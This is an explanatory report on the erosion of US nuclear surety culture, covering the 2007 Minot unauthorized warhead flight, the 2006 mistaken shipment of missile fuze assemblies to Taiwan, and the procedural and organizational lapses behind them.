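# The Erosion of US Nuclear Surety Culture, from the 2007 Minot Incident to the 2014 Missile-Crew Cheating Scandal

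## What is nuclear surety and who keeps it?

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for the people, procedures and equipment that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure, reliable and under authorized control. Most of it is routine work. Crews check warheads and record who has them, guards control who gets near them, and inspectors check that the work is done properly. Between 2006 and 2014 this work went wrong several times. The military supply system sent missile fuzing parts to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries, a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and missile launch officers in Montana shared answers to their monthly tests. No weapon detonated, but the episodes ended the careers of senior Air Force leaders and led the Pentagon to change how it runs the nuclear force.

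Investigators kept returning to surety culture, the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people follow surety procedures when nobody is checking.

### What the term covers

People in the field sum up surety as the "always/never rule", meaning that a nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense gives this rule in its handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*, but concedes there that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety. The chapter treats surety as safety, security and control, while the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) groups safety, security and reliability. The difference matters little, because the official definition counts "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the outcomes to avoid, which makes reliability part of surety. That definition comes from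 the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive in force during the cheating scandal.

For safety, designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Security means keeping thieves, saboteurs and anyone else without permission away from the weapons. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as designed. Control covers the codes and command arrangements that let only the President authorize use, and physical control, which at its simplest means knowing where each weapon is and who is responsible for it.

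These aims conflict. The Air Force describes a "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the United States could use its weapons quickly, yet no single person or faulty part should be able to set one off. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which replaced the 2013 directive, defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur. Because officials accept that no single measure is perfect, they use layers of protection. Some are hardware inside the warhead, which must work in an accident without human action. Others, such as checking a label or signing for a delivery, work only if people keep doing them. The failures of 2006 to 2014 came from these human layers.

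Two government departments share responsibility for nuclear surety. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration designs, builds and dismantles the weapons, and moves them to and from the military. The Department of Defense has custody for most of a weapon's life. Within it, the Air Force and the Navy each answer for the surety of their own weapons, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets inspection policy, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency checks the inspectors' work. Commanders at every level and everyone who handles a weapon are also responsible. Mission ownership is narrower than this shared responsibility and means having a named senior leader whose main daily job is the nuclear mission and who answers for it. The lack of such a leader became a central complaint after 2007.

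### Surety failures and nuclear accidents

A surety failure is any lapse in this protection, whether or not harm follows. A nuclear weapon accident is more serious and more specific. The list of accidents in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) includes accidental launch, the loss or destruction of a weapon, fire, explosion, radioactive contamination, a hazard to the public, and handling errors that could start a weapon's arming sequence.

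Military reporting codes distinguish accidents from less serious events. "Broken Arrow" means an accident. "Bent Spear" means a lesser event of significant interest, including a violation of handling or security rules, and the 2007 flight from Minot was a Bent Spear. Official definitions of "incident" vary. In the 2014 manual, the term covers both accidents and hostile acts, while in the 2024 instruction it covers only intentional acts by a suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist. Under the 2024 definition, the Minot flight would not be a nuclear weapon incident, although everyone who investigated it called it one.

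Accident counts are a poor measure of surety culture. The Pentagon has acknowledged at least 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, including the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, was known for strictness in those years, but it also routinely flew nuclear-armed bombers, which the Air Force of 2007 did not. A force that seldom moves its weapons can go a long time without an accident while its habits get worse.

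### The forces and their bases

The United States keeps nuclear weapons on bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The Air Force runs the bombers and the land-based missiles. Its nuclear bombers are the B-52, which carries nuclear cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets), and the B-2. Both also fly conventional missions. The land-based missile is the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. The missiles stand in silos spread across the countryside around three bases, ready to launch at all times. Missileers, the officers who would launch them, keep watch in pairs in underground launch control centers and call each duty shift an alert.

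| Base | State | Nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Minot | North Dakota | B-52 bombers and Minuteman III missiles |
| Barksdale | Louisiana | B-52 bombers; headquarters of Eighth Air Force |
| Malmstrom | Montana | Minuteman III missiles |
| F.E. Warren | Wyoming | Minuteman III missiles; headquarters of Twentieth Air Force |

The main combat unit at each base is a wing. Bomber wings report to Eighth Air Force and missile wings to Twentieth Air Force, which both report to a major command. Until June 1992 that was Strategic Air Command (SAC). For the next 17 years the bombers and missiles had no nuclear command of their own. Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC), headquartered at Barksdale, began operations in August 2009, took over the missiles that December and added the nuclear bombers in February 2010. U.S. Strategic Command, a separate joint headquarters, is responsible for strategic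 nuclear operations across the services.

The Navy's ballistic missile submarines carry the rest of the long-range force. A single specialist office, Strategic Systems Programs, has managed their missiles since 1957. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that this office had hardly changed since the Cold War. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, chaired the task force that wrote the report. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which trains sailors to run the reactors on its submarines and aircraft carriers, has its own organization and rules. It is part of this history only because instructors there also cheated on tests.

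By 2007 the whole force had become much smaller. The United States had more than 9,000 deployed strategic warheads in the late 1980s and planned to have no more than 2,200 by 2012. The variety of equipment shrank less. Between 1990 and 2007 the Air Force went from three types of nuclear bomber to two, from three types of ICBM to one, and from seven types of strategic warhead to five. It still had two types of cruise missile. Each weapon system has its own safety rules, so the demands on the people who looked after the weapons fell much less than the number of warheads.

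### The tools of surety

Nuclear crews work from checklists. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires US Air Force crews to perform surety procedures exactly as written, and Pentagon policy allows departures from established procedure only in an emergency. A crew that thinks of a quicker method has to get the procedure changed before using that method.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones" where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must know the task well enough to catch a wrong step promptly. Giving one person alone the opportunity to tamper violates the rule, even if that person touches nothing. In the missile force, the launch keys are also too far apart for one person to turn both, according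 to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The rule is a good defense against a saboteur or one careless worker, but it does much less when both people share a mistaken belief, such as that the missile in front of them is carrying a dummy warhead.

Custody records establish who is responsible for a weapon at a given moment. Under the strict procedure, the people at a handover check the serial number on the weapon itself, write it down and sign for the weapon. In 2007 the Air Force still did this for ICBM warheads, which regularly leave the base for the silos, but had stopped for bomber weapons.

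Commanders use the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to decide who may do nuclear work. Each candidate goes through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel records, a check of professional qualifications and an interview. Monitoring continues for as long as the person holds the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses it. The way commanders ran the program in the missile force later became a grievance.

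A nuclear surety inspection tests whether a unit handles nuclear weapons to standard. The Department of Defense manual, as amended in 2021, calls it a nuclear weapons technical inspection and requires one at least every 24 months for any unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons. Inspectors review the unit's management, technical work, tools, storage, security, supply and Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) files. Crews mostly demonstrate their work on training weapons. A failure can end a commander's career, and the service must report it to the responsible assistant secretary of defense within 24 hours.

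Readiness inspections test whether a unit can get its weapons and its aircraft or missiles ready for war. For bomber units, these inspections had become less demanding. The Defense Science Board found that a wing sometimes had to prepare only one aircraft.

Before any nuclear work begins, the service must certify the procedures, people, equipment, software, building and unit involved. A unit must pass its technical inspection to qualify. A decertified wing keeps its aircraft and crews, but it may not do the nuclear work concerned until it qualifies again.

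### Why the work is hard to sustain

If deterrence works, nobody ever fires a nuclear weapon, so the people who look after the weapons almost never see a result. A crew that drops conventional bombs learns within minutes whether it did the job well, but someone checking a cruise missile's payload for the hundredth time nearly always just confirms the paperwork. Skipping the check saves time and usually has no noticeable consequence, because other people are supposed to check as well. That redundancy protects the weapon, but it also hides lapses in the individual checks.

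The Defense Science Board thought this had changed attitudes in the bomber force. Cold War crews also expected never to deliver a weapon, but they treated every step as preparation for an operation they might have to carry out that day. By 2007 crews regarded the work as an exercise in which they took some weapons out, loaded them on a B-52, unloaded them and put them back. One experienced aircraft commander told the board's task force, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." The bombers had come off daily alert in September 1991, and most of the people handling their weapons had never stood alert. This evidence comes from interviews, and the task force warned that broad statements about attitudes are risky. Several of its members were retired senior officers, so the comparison with the Cold War probably relies partly on memory.

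The loss of daily alert cannot explain everything either. Missileers never stopped standing alert, and the same task force judged in 2007 that the ICBM force remained tightly focused on its mission, yet six years later that force had a cheating scandal. The submarine force kept most of its Cold War focus, though its work is at least as repetitive and its missiles are just as unlikely to be fired. Monotony makes surety hard to maintain, but it does not determine whether an organization will fail.

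Supervisors never saw missileers perform their real task, launching on a valid order and at no other time, because the occasion never arose. They saw the results of a monthly written proficiency test, with a passing score of 90 percent, and of an inspection every year or two. Scores were one of the few things a commander could compare.

### Timeline, 1992 to 2014

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1992 | The Air Force disbands SAC and divides its bombers, missiles and tanker aircraft among other commands. |
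| 1993 | The ICBMs move again, from Air Combat Command to Air Force Space Command. |
| 1995 | A Pentagon advisory committee warns that nuclear experience in the bomber force will soon run out unless commanders renew it. |
| March 1996 | Nuclear readiness inspections of the bombers resume after a break of about three years. |
| 1998 | A Defense Science Board task force calls for an immediate reversal of the decline in the value placed on nuclear expertise. |
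| 2006 | The military supply system ships four forward section assemblies, the nose-cone parts that hold a Minuteman warhead's fuzing equipment, to Taiwan by mistake. |
| August 30, 2007 | A B-52 carries six nuclear warheads from Minot to Barksdale without authorization. |
| February 2008 | The Pentagon releases the Defense Science Board's report on the Minot flight. |
| March 2008 | The Pentagon discloses the Taiwan shipment. |
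| June 2008 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates removes the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. |
| October 2008 | The new Air Force secretary, Michael Donley, announces the creation of AFGSC. |
| August 2009 | AFGSC begins operations. |
| December 2009 | AFGSC takes over the ICBMs. |
| February 2010 | AFGSC takes over the nuclear bombers. |
| August 2013 | The missile wing at Malmstrom fails a nuclear surety inspection. |
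| January 2014 | The Air Force discloses cheating on proficiency tests by missileers at Malmstrom. |
| February 2014 | The Navy discloses cheating by instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina. |
| November 2014 | Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel publishes the results of two reviews of the nuclear forces and orders changes. |

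## How did six nuclear warheads leave Minot unnoticed?

On the morning of August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot towed twelve cruise missiles out of storage and delivered them to a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale the next day. All twelve should have been unarmed, but six still had nuclear warheads inside, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realized it. The mistake began with a muddled schedule, which sent the airmen to fetch the wrong missiles. Several later checks should have caught it, but the people responsible skipped them or only partly completed them.

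### The swapped missiles

The Air Force was retiring the Advanced Cruise Missile, which carries a single W80-1 nuclear warhead, and was gathering the missiles at Barksdale. Technicians at Minot first replaced the warheads with dummy payloads. B-52s then flew the missiles south, six under each wing. Each set of six hung from a pylon, a frame that crews attach to the wing in one piece, and staff planned the work by pylon number. Air Combat Command, which ran the bombers, chose these "tactical ferry" flights over ground transport because they would take 8 months instead of 24 and cost $1.6 million less.

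The plan for August 30 listed two pylons, GZ203 and GZ377. According to the Defense Science Board, staff in Minot's munitions squadron then decided to replace GZ203 with a pylon whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents used for daily work, so GZ203, with its warheads still installed, stayed on the list for the flight.

Air Combat Command appointed Major General Douglas Raaberg to investigate, and he interviewed more than 70 witnesses. His *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* describes a squadron that printed a signed weekly schedule and then ignored it. Supervisors came to planning meetings with blank notebooks and worked from slides prepared by a very junior airman. After they signed off the schedule on August 16, someone, most likely the sergeant in charge of weapons maintenance, replaced pylon GZ203 with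 GZ358. Schedulers corrected the detailed task list but not the slides. The maintenance shop prepared GZ358 and GZ377. A week later the supervisors used the old slides to plan the flight, which put GZ203 back on the schedule.

Staff rushed their last meeting, on August 23, because the power was about to go off in the maintenance building. A supervisor copied the pylon numbers from the meeting onto a whiteboard in the weapons handling section. The experienced production superintendent, who knew which pylons were ready, was about to retire and had stopped attending the important meetings. Raaberg thought the superintendent would have caught the error.

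### Four failed checks

These are the main times, from a sequence of events published by the U.S. Air Force and from Raaberg's account of the shelters.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29, 8:20 a.m. | Airmen at Minot open the shelter that holds GZ377, the unarmed pylon. |
| 8:49 a.m. | They open the shelter that holds GZ203. |
| 9:12 a.m. | They tow GZ203 out with six warheads aboard. |
| 9:25 a.m. | The munitions control center approves the move to the aircraft. |
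| 10:14 a.m. to 5:12 p.m. | A load crew attaches both pylons to the B-52. |
| August 30, 6:45 a.m. | The aircrew arrives to inspect the aircraft. |
| 8:40 a.m. | The B-52 takes off. |
| 11:23 a.m. | It lands at Barksdale. |
| 7:20 to 8:37 p.m. | Crews at Barksdale remove the pylons. |
| 8:37 to 8:50 p.m. | They identify the warheads and set up security. |

Live and dummy missiles look the same from outside. To tell them apart, an airman has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in the missile and read the label inside. The Defense Science Board counted four groups that should have verified the payloads before takeoff.

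The breakout crew, which opened the shelter, had to check every missile in it before anyone did other work there. Pylon GZ203 shared the shelter with four others, and the door was open for only about 22 minutes before GZ203 left, which Raaberg concluded was too short for a complete check. The sergeant who ran the operation testified that he had told two colleagues to check GZ203, had not seen them use a flashlight or a checklist, and had accepted an assurance that it was "good to go." One of the two was new to the job and denied that anyone had given him the task.

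The convoy crew had to verify the payload before connecting a pylon to the tow vehicle, but neither driver did. The one who towed GZ377 knew about the step but said he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry." He was right about his own pylon, which had a paper sign on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE." GZ203 had no signs. Surveillance photographs of both pylons leaving the storage area clearly show the difference.

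According to the Defense Science Board, the crew chief at the aircraft should have verified the payloads before accepting the missiles. Raaberg does not mention this check. He found that the technical manuals required the load crew to confirm that each missile was in its safe setting, but not to look at what it carried. The two inquiries evidently understood the rules differently. The board acknowledged that it had pieced together its account of the rules from written directives and conversations with bomber wing leaders.

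The aircrew was the last group required to check the missiles. Its radar navigator was responsible for the weapons and had to inspect all twelve, but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon, where all six were unarmed. The navigator told Raaberg that the squadron trained its members to do only a spot check. Most witnesses thought even a spot check should have included both pylons. Barksdale had also sent the minimum crew of three, which left no second weapons-qualified navigator to help. The aircraft commander was not currently qualified for nuclear missions, although the order for the flights required it.

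### Two warnings outside the chain

The munitions control center at Minot kept a database of every weapon's status that correctly listed GZ203 as armed, so the error could also have been found without looking through the little window. The controller on duty approved the move without opening the database. He testified that nobody had trained him to check the status of ferry pylons, and his supervisor admitted never teaching the controllers to do so. The database still showed the warheads in place after the missiles had reached Louisiana.

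The other warning came in a phone call between the handling team's assistant section chief and the head of the maintenance bay while the team was at the shelters. When he mentioned that the team was moving pylon GZ203, she immediately objected that it had never been through her shop. He looked at a schedule, did not find GZ203, and called the team. A team member told him he had the wrong schedule and that GZ203 was on the whiteboard. He checked the whiteboard and a second schedule, decided the team was right, and never called her back.

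The assistant chief took the warning seriously enough to investigate it, but he checked the slides against a whiteboard that repeated their error, and nobody went to look at the missiles. Raaberg was confident that the bay chief would have stopped the move if the assistant chief had told her what the team was saying.

### How Barksdale found the warheads

The B-52 sat at Barksdale through the afternoon. That evening, a convoy crew began preparing the missiles for the weapons storage area. The crew had the same reason as everyone at Minot to expect twelve dummy warheads, but it followed the procedure for verifying the payloads and found the nuclear warheads on one pylon.

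Based on the times in the table, the discovery came almost exactly 36 hours after the Minot crew opened the shelter. Nobody missed the warheads during that time, according to Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

Raaberg thought that either wing might have prevented the flight if it had handled the whole job. Barksdale's maintenance staff worked from a single schedule and, in his judgment, would have noticed the swapped pylon. Minot's aircrews flew with full crews and had taken a ferry-flight course that covered how to check each missile. The mission instead combined Minot's scheduling with a Barksdale aircrew. Raaberg's view is a guess about what people would have done, but the training records and crew lists give it some support.

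### How the procedures had loosened

Air Force leaders first presented the flight as a lapse by a few people. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), Major General Richard Newton repeatedly called it an "isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen. But he also said adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases, which a reporter said sounded like a gradual decline. Senator John Warner later raised much the same objection to the findings of Raaberg's investigation.

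The Defense Science Board found that practices had changed in several ways over the years. A proper status check of a storage shelter should take about 45 minutes and must be finished before any other work begins. To save time, breakout and convoy crews had begun working simultaneously, so one crew hitched up the trailer while the other was still checking. The drivers could assume that the check was under way, and the people checking were under pressure to keep up.

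Markings had also become less conspicuous. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a pylon of unarmed missiles and stood orange cones around it. By 2007 Minot used ordinary sheets of paper. The rules required the markings to be easy to see but did not specify what they should look like, and Raaberg found that airmen varied the number and position of the sheets. A missing sheet therefore did not alarm anyone, though it should have meant that the missiles were armed.

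The loss of signed custody transfers for bomber weapons probably mattered most. The Air Force had kept them only for ICBM warheads, reasoning that bomber weapons moved only within the base for exercises. It did not bring the signatures back when B-52s began carrying the missiles to Louisiana. Raaberg found a 1978 custody form for aircraft weapons still available on an Air Force website, but as far as he knew, nobody used it.

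Crews also disagreed about what "verify" meant. Breakout crews and aircrews had checklists requiring them to "verify which payload is installed," but some did not think this meant a physical check. Others were unsure whether the nuclear procedures applied to a missile with a dummy inside, although the same checklist covered every payload. The board heard this from crews not involved in the flight, which is good evidence that the lapse was not isolated. Raaberg found similar confusion among Barksdale's aircrews, some of whom believed that the rules allowed spot checks. Neither inquiry could determine how often crews had skipped the checks before August 2007.

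Strategic Air Command had regularly kept armed and unarmed missiles in the same shelter long before reporters were surprised to learn that Minot did so. The practice was tolerable as long as people marked the missiles clearly and checked them all. It became more dangerous as those habits weakened, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan would call normalization of deviance.

Scheduled inspections gave little hint of the problem. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003, over the loading of a missile. Raaberg saw no trend in the results. But he found that on June 25, 2007, nine weeks before the incident, a two-person handling crew had failed an unannounced test of the same shelter and missile checks that went wrong in August. The sergeant on that crew was also on the team that collected GZ203.

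### Why four checks gave so little protection

Four checks sound like ample protection. The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that each crew fails to notice a live warhead 1 time in 100, and that one crew's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that all four miss it is

(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1 time in 500 all four crews skip the check together, because they all believe that the missiles are unarmed. On the other 499 occasions they work independently, as before. The chance that the warhead gets through is now

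1/500 + (499/500) × (1/100,000,000) ≈ 1/500.

The shared belief makes failure about 200,000 times more likely. More careful crews would hardly help, because even if each one missed a warhead only 1 time in 1,000 when it checked, the overall chance of failure would still be about 1 in 500. Adding a fifth crew that shared the belief would not help either.

The checks at Minot were not fully independent. The schedule listed both pylons as ready, which gave everyone who handled the missiles afterward the same reason to be less careful, and each group could see that the previous one had let them through. Aircrew members at Barksdale described the job as moving "carcasses" from one place to another. Raaberg summed up the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification."

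The Defense Science Board acknowledged that the false belief about the missiles might explain the skipped checks, but it also pointed to wider confusion about the rules. Barksdale's convoy crew had presumably heard the same thing and still checked the missiles. The belief seems to have been dangerous mainly where crews already treated the check as optional.

The most useful safeguards in such a case do not rely on what people expect to find. The board recommended that crews resume checking serial numbers and signing for every nuclear-capable missile, whatever they thought was inside, and that the Air Force store armed and unarmed missiles separately. Raaberg proposed using a Geiger counter or similar radiation detector to test every missile that left the storage area.

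### What was at risk

There was no realistic danger of a nuclear explosion. The missiles had no electrical power during the flight, and the crew could not have armed or launched them. Raaberg also reported that the missiles' codes had not been compromised. The warheads were always on an Air Force base or aboard an Air Force plane.

After loading, the B-52 stood on the flight line at Minot for more than 15 hours, and then at Barksdale for most of a day. Newton told reporters that the weapons were "secure at all times," though he admitted that their protection was "not up to the standards that we would have liked." At the Senate hearing, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell confirmed that Minot had not provided the extra guards that nuclear weapons require on a flight line. Their absence would have made theft or sabotage easier, but an intruder would have had to know that the warheads were there,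 and the Air Force itself did not know.

There was also some risk of an accident in the air. In an emergency the crew could have dropped single missiles or a whole pylon to shed weight, without knowing that the missiles contained plutonium. Levin asked whether a warhead could scatter its plutonium if it hit the ground. Darnell did not know, but Larry Welch, who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, answered that this would happen only if the warhead's conventional explosive detonated, which he considered very unlikely in a fall. He was more worried that someone with access to a warhead might set off the explosive deliberately.

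Senators brought up the Palomares crash, in which conventional explosives in two bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the countryside. The W80 contains a newer explosive that is much harder to set off by fire or impact. Warner suggested at the hearing that the public was never in danger, and Darnell agreed. In a later, more careful written answer, Darnell put the chance that an aircraft accident would release plutonium by crushing or puncturing the warhead at "very small, albeit not zero."

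### Who was punished

The Air Force removed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October 2007 Air Combat Command also dismissed three colonels: the commander of the 5th Bomb Wing at Minot, the head of its maintenance group and the head of Barksdale's operations group. The command barred the 5th Bomb Wing from its nuclear duties and suspended the ferry flights.

Witnesses told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Air Force had removed seven leaders in all by February 2008. It first suspended about 90 people from nuclear work, then restored some after Raaberg established who was involved. He estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty, roughly 10 in handling the missiles and the rest in scheduling. Thirteen faced action under military law.

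Raaberg examined the chain of command up to Air Combat Command and placed the fault at wing level and below. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, instead traced the incident to years of inattention by senior leaders. Gates dismissed the heads of the Air Force in June 2008.

Raaberg's own findings show that the wing commanders had little to do with the warheads in practice. A lieutenant kept the inventory at Minot and told Raaberg that he alone was accountable for the warheads. The dismissed wing commander and maintenance chief had both arrived in June 2007, less than three months before the flight. The Defense Science Board thought the problems behind the flight had been developing for more than a decade.

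## How did missile fuzes reach Taiwan as helicopter batteries?

On August 1, 2006, staff at a military warehouse in Utah began shipping four containers to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries. The containers held forward section assemblies for the Mk-12 reentry vehicle of the Minuteman III missile. These classified nose-cone parts send the electrical signal that sets off a warhead at the right height above its target. Taiwan kept them in storage for about 17 months, and nobody in the United States noticed they were gone. The shipment took place a year before the Minot flight but came to light seven months after it.

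Gates gave the investigation to Admiral Kirkland Donald, head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008) drew on 20 investigators, who visited the bases, watched crews and re-enacted parts of the shipping process. The website Arms Control Wonk obtained the report through a freedom of information request, as Lewis explains in *Donald Report*, but censors had removed large parts of it. One of the removed passages covers March 2005, when the trouble began.

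| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | F.E. Warren sends four surplus assemblies to the depot at Hill Air Force Base, Utah. |
| June 16, 2006 | The depot receives Taiwan's order for four helicopter batteries. |
| August 1, 2006 | The depot starts shipping the assemblies. |
| October 25, 2006 | Three of them reach an aviation depot at Tainan, Taiwan. |
| November 9, 2006 | The fourth arrives. |
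| January 19, 2007 | A paper report of the wrong delivery enters the US system. |
| June 5, 2007 | The US Army office handling the sale follows up electronically. |
| March 20, 2008 | US officials realize what Taiwan has. |
| March 21, 2008 | US representatives in Taiwan take custody of the assemblies. |
| March 25, 2008 | The assemblies return to Hill, and the Pentagon discloses the mistake. |

### How the fuzes became batteries

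The Defense Logistics Agency, which stores and ships goods for all the services, was responsible for the depot at Hill. In 2002 it had hired a private company, EG&G, to take over work there from government employees, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is Privatization at Fault?*. During or after the move from Wyoming, someone recorded the assemblies under a helicopter battery's stock number, the code that identifies each kind of item in the supply system. The assemblies went into unclassified storage, although the depot had a classified area.

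In 2008, Donald's team found errors at the depot and the missile bases that he thought resembled those behind the shipment. One was an outdated delivery address. After the Defense Logistics Agency took over receiving at Hill in the 1990s, it set up separate addresses for classified and unclassified goods, but the Air Force staff who managed the assemblies never replaced the old address, which had served for both, in their records.

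The labels were unreliable too. Staff reused shipping containers without removing the old markings, so a label might describe the previous contents. Some Mk-12 containers bore the stock number of an empty barrel, and others had a packaging-instruction number that looked much like a stock number. The packaging instructions required that number on the outside of the container, but another Air Force rule prohibited it on classified shipments.

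EG&G's receiving staff had to open any container that arrived without the proper stock number markings and identify its contents, but Donald found that they did not. A look inside would probably have revealed the mistake. According to SpaceWar's *US Sent Taiwan Nuke Fuses By Mistake*, Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne said that the 22-inch, needle-nosed part does not look like a helicopter battery.

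The depot could also have noticed that four classified parts had not reached its classified storage. It kept a file of notices of incoming classified shipments, but staff did not keep the notices in date order or remove them when the goods arrived, so overdue shipments were hard to spot. Computer systems that should have sent reminders about missing deliveries did not always do so.

The false identification was probably more than a year old by the time Taiwan's order came in. The people who filled the order were asked for four batteries and had four containers with a battery's stock number.

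### What happened when Taiwan complained

Taiwanese officials said they immediately told the United States that they had not received the batteries, according to Arms Control Today's *Taiwan Fuse Shipment Reveals Nuclear Security Gaps*. The first formal complaint in Donald's timeline is a supply discrepancy report, the standard form for wrong or damaged goods, dated ten weeks after the last container arrived. The Army office then took more than four months to follow up, which broke the rules on such reports.

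The two governments spent months misunderstanding each other. 6abc reported that Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, said US officials thought the dispute was about different sorts of batteries and tried to reimburse Taiwan. A Taiwanese official said the Pentagon first asked Taiwan to dispose of the parts. Donald's finding that the Defense Logistics Agency authorized disposal without establishing what the goods were supports this account. If Taiwan had complied, the United States might never have learned that it had sent classified fuzing equipment abroad.

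US officials did not realize until March 20, 2008, that Taiwan had received missile fuzes instead of helicopter batteries. They told Gates and President George W. Bush on March 21, the day before Taiwan's presidential election, according to the Taipei Times (2008). China, which claims Taiwan and objects to US arms sales there, protested, and Bush discussed the shipment by phone with President Hu Jintao.

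The assemblies contain no explosives or nuclear material. Their 1960s design remained classified because the missiles still used it. Investigators examined the four assemblies alongside three that had never left US custody and found no evidence that anyone had compromised them.

### Why no inventory caught the loss

Time reports that at least six quarterly inventory checks, and possibly eight, failed to reveal that the assemblies were missing. According to Arms Control Today, EG&G's contract allowed it to leave surplus material out of those checks, so it probably never counted the assemblies. This account is more convincing because it draws on an Air Force audit of the depot. But a quarterly count might have missed their absence anyway, because someone relying on the labels would have counted the assemblies as four batteries before the shipment and found four fewer batteries afterward, as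 the records showed.

To catch the mistake, the Air Force needed a separate list of the assemblies by serial number and someone to compare it regularly with the actual assemblies. Donald found no such independent check. He concluded that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency had relied entirely on ordinary supply procedures and had failed to follow them.

The Air Force could not work out how many Mk-12 assemblies it should have, because its records of how many it had acquired, used up, disposed of and kept were incomplete. After the discovery in Taiwan, officials found a fifth assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery. It had reached the depot about a year after the other four, by a similar route. The fifth assembly is the best evidence that the Taiwan shipment was not a one-off mistake.

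In June 2008 the Financial Times reported that hundreds of nuclear missile parts were missing, according to Newser's *Nuclear Parts Still Missing*. A Pentagon spokesman replied that an incomplete paper trail is different from a missing part. That is true, but without complete records the Air Force could not show that no parts were missing.

EG&G advertised only one error in classified shipments for every 180,000 transactions. It counted only errors that recipients had formally reported, and Air Force auditors found in 2005 that bases failed to file the required reports 61 percent of the time. If recipients reported only 39 percent of the errors in classified shipments, the real rate was about

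(1/180,000) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1 in 70,000.

Errors that nobody noticed would make it higher still.

After the incident, the Air Force decided to track each nuclear-related item throughout its life and to take distribution back from the Defense Logistics Agency. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management endorsed this in September 2008. In January 2010, however, auditors reported that 107 items at Hill, worth more than $2.6 million, were not in any inventory system. They also found missile parts in containers with outdated markings, according to KSL's *Hill AFB's handling of nuke items criticized*.

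### How nuclear parts became ordinary stock

Until the late 1990s, the Air Force ran a separate supply system for nuclear parts. The Nuclear Weapons Directorate at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio managed 11,796 nuclear-related items, including the Mk-12 assemblies. It had its own item managers, a warehouse with a separate area for classified equipment, and a central database that included serial numbers.

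In 1995 a federal base-closure commission recommended shutting the San Antonio logistics center. The Air Force moved responsibility for the missile parts to Hill, but gave up the dedicated warehouse and the database and began managing the assemblies as general supplies. In July 1999 its logistics headquarters abolished the special category for nuclear parts and divided the items among three general depots. In October 2001 Air Force Space Command, which then ran the missiles, told its bases to transfer to ordinary base supply any such parts that munitions accounting officers still held. It promised that units would get parts free and that Hill would have standard data for long-term support.

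These were reasonable aims, but Donald concluded that individual commands had made the decisions without understanding how they would affect the whole system. The Air Force also canceled detailed local instructions for shipping and receiving nuclear weapons components, and the depots that inherited the work did not replace them. After Kelly closed, no single office was responsible for giving item managers standard training.

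Gates said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008) that some mistakes are inevitable in a general supply system that moves large quantities of mostly cheap goods, but that they are unacceptable with sensitive classified parts.

When the one base closed, the Air Force could have re-established its special controls in Utah. The general system's rules did not allow what happened to the four assemblies, and Donald thought that flawless work within those rules could have kept the parts under control. But giving up the special controls was dangerous because it removed the backup for when people made mistakes.

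### Warnings and inspections

Auditors had described most of these weaknesses before anyone knew about the shipment. Air Force auditors reported in July 2005 that EG&G was not filing discrepancy reports when it should. The remedy was to ask the Defense Logistics Agency to follow the procedures, but Donald's team found that EG&G was still not filing the reports in 2008. In November 2005 auditors found that depot supply staff had failed to open and inspect containers. A year later, in the month the fourth assembly reached Taiwan, the Pentagon's inspector general found that people counting stock at the logistics agency's depots did not always open boxes either.

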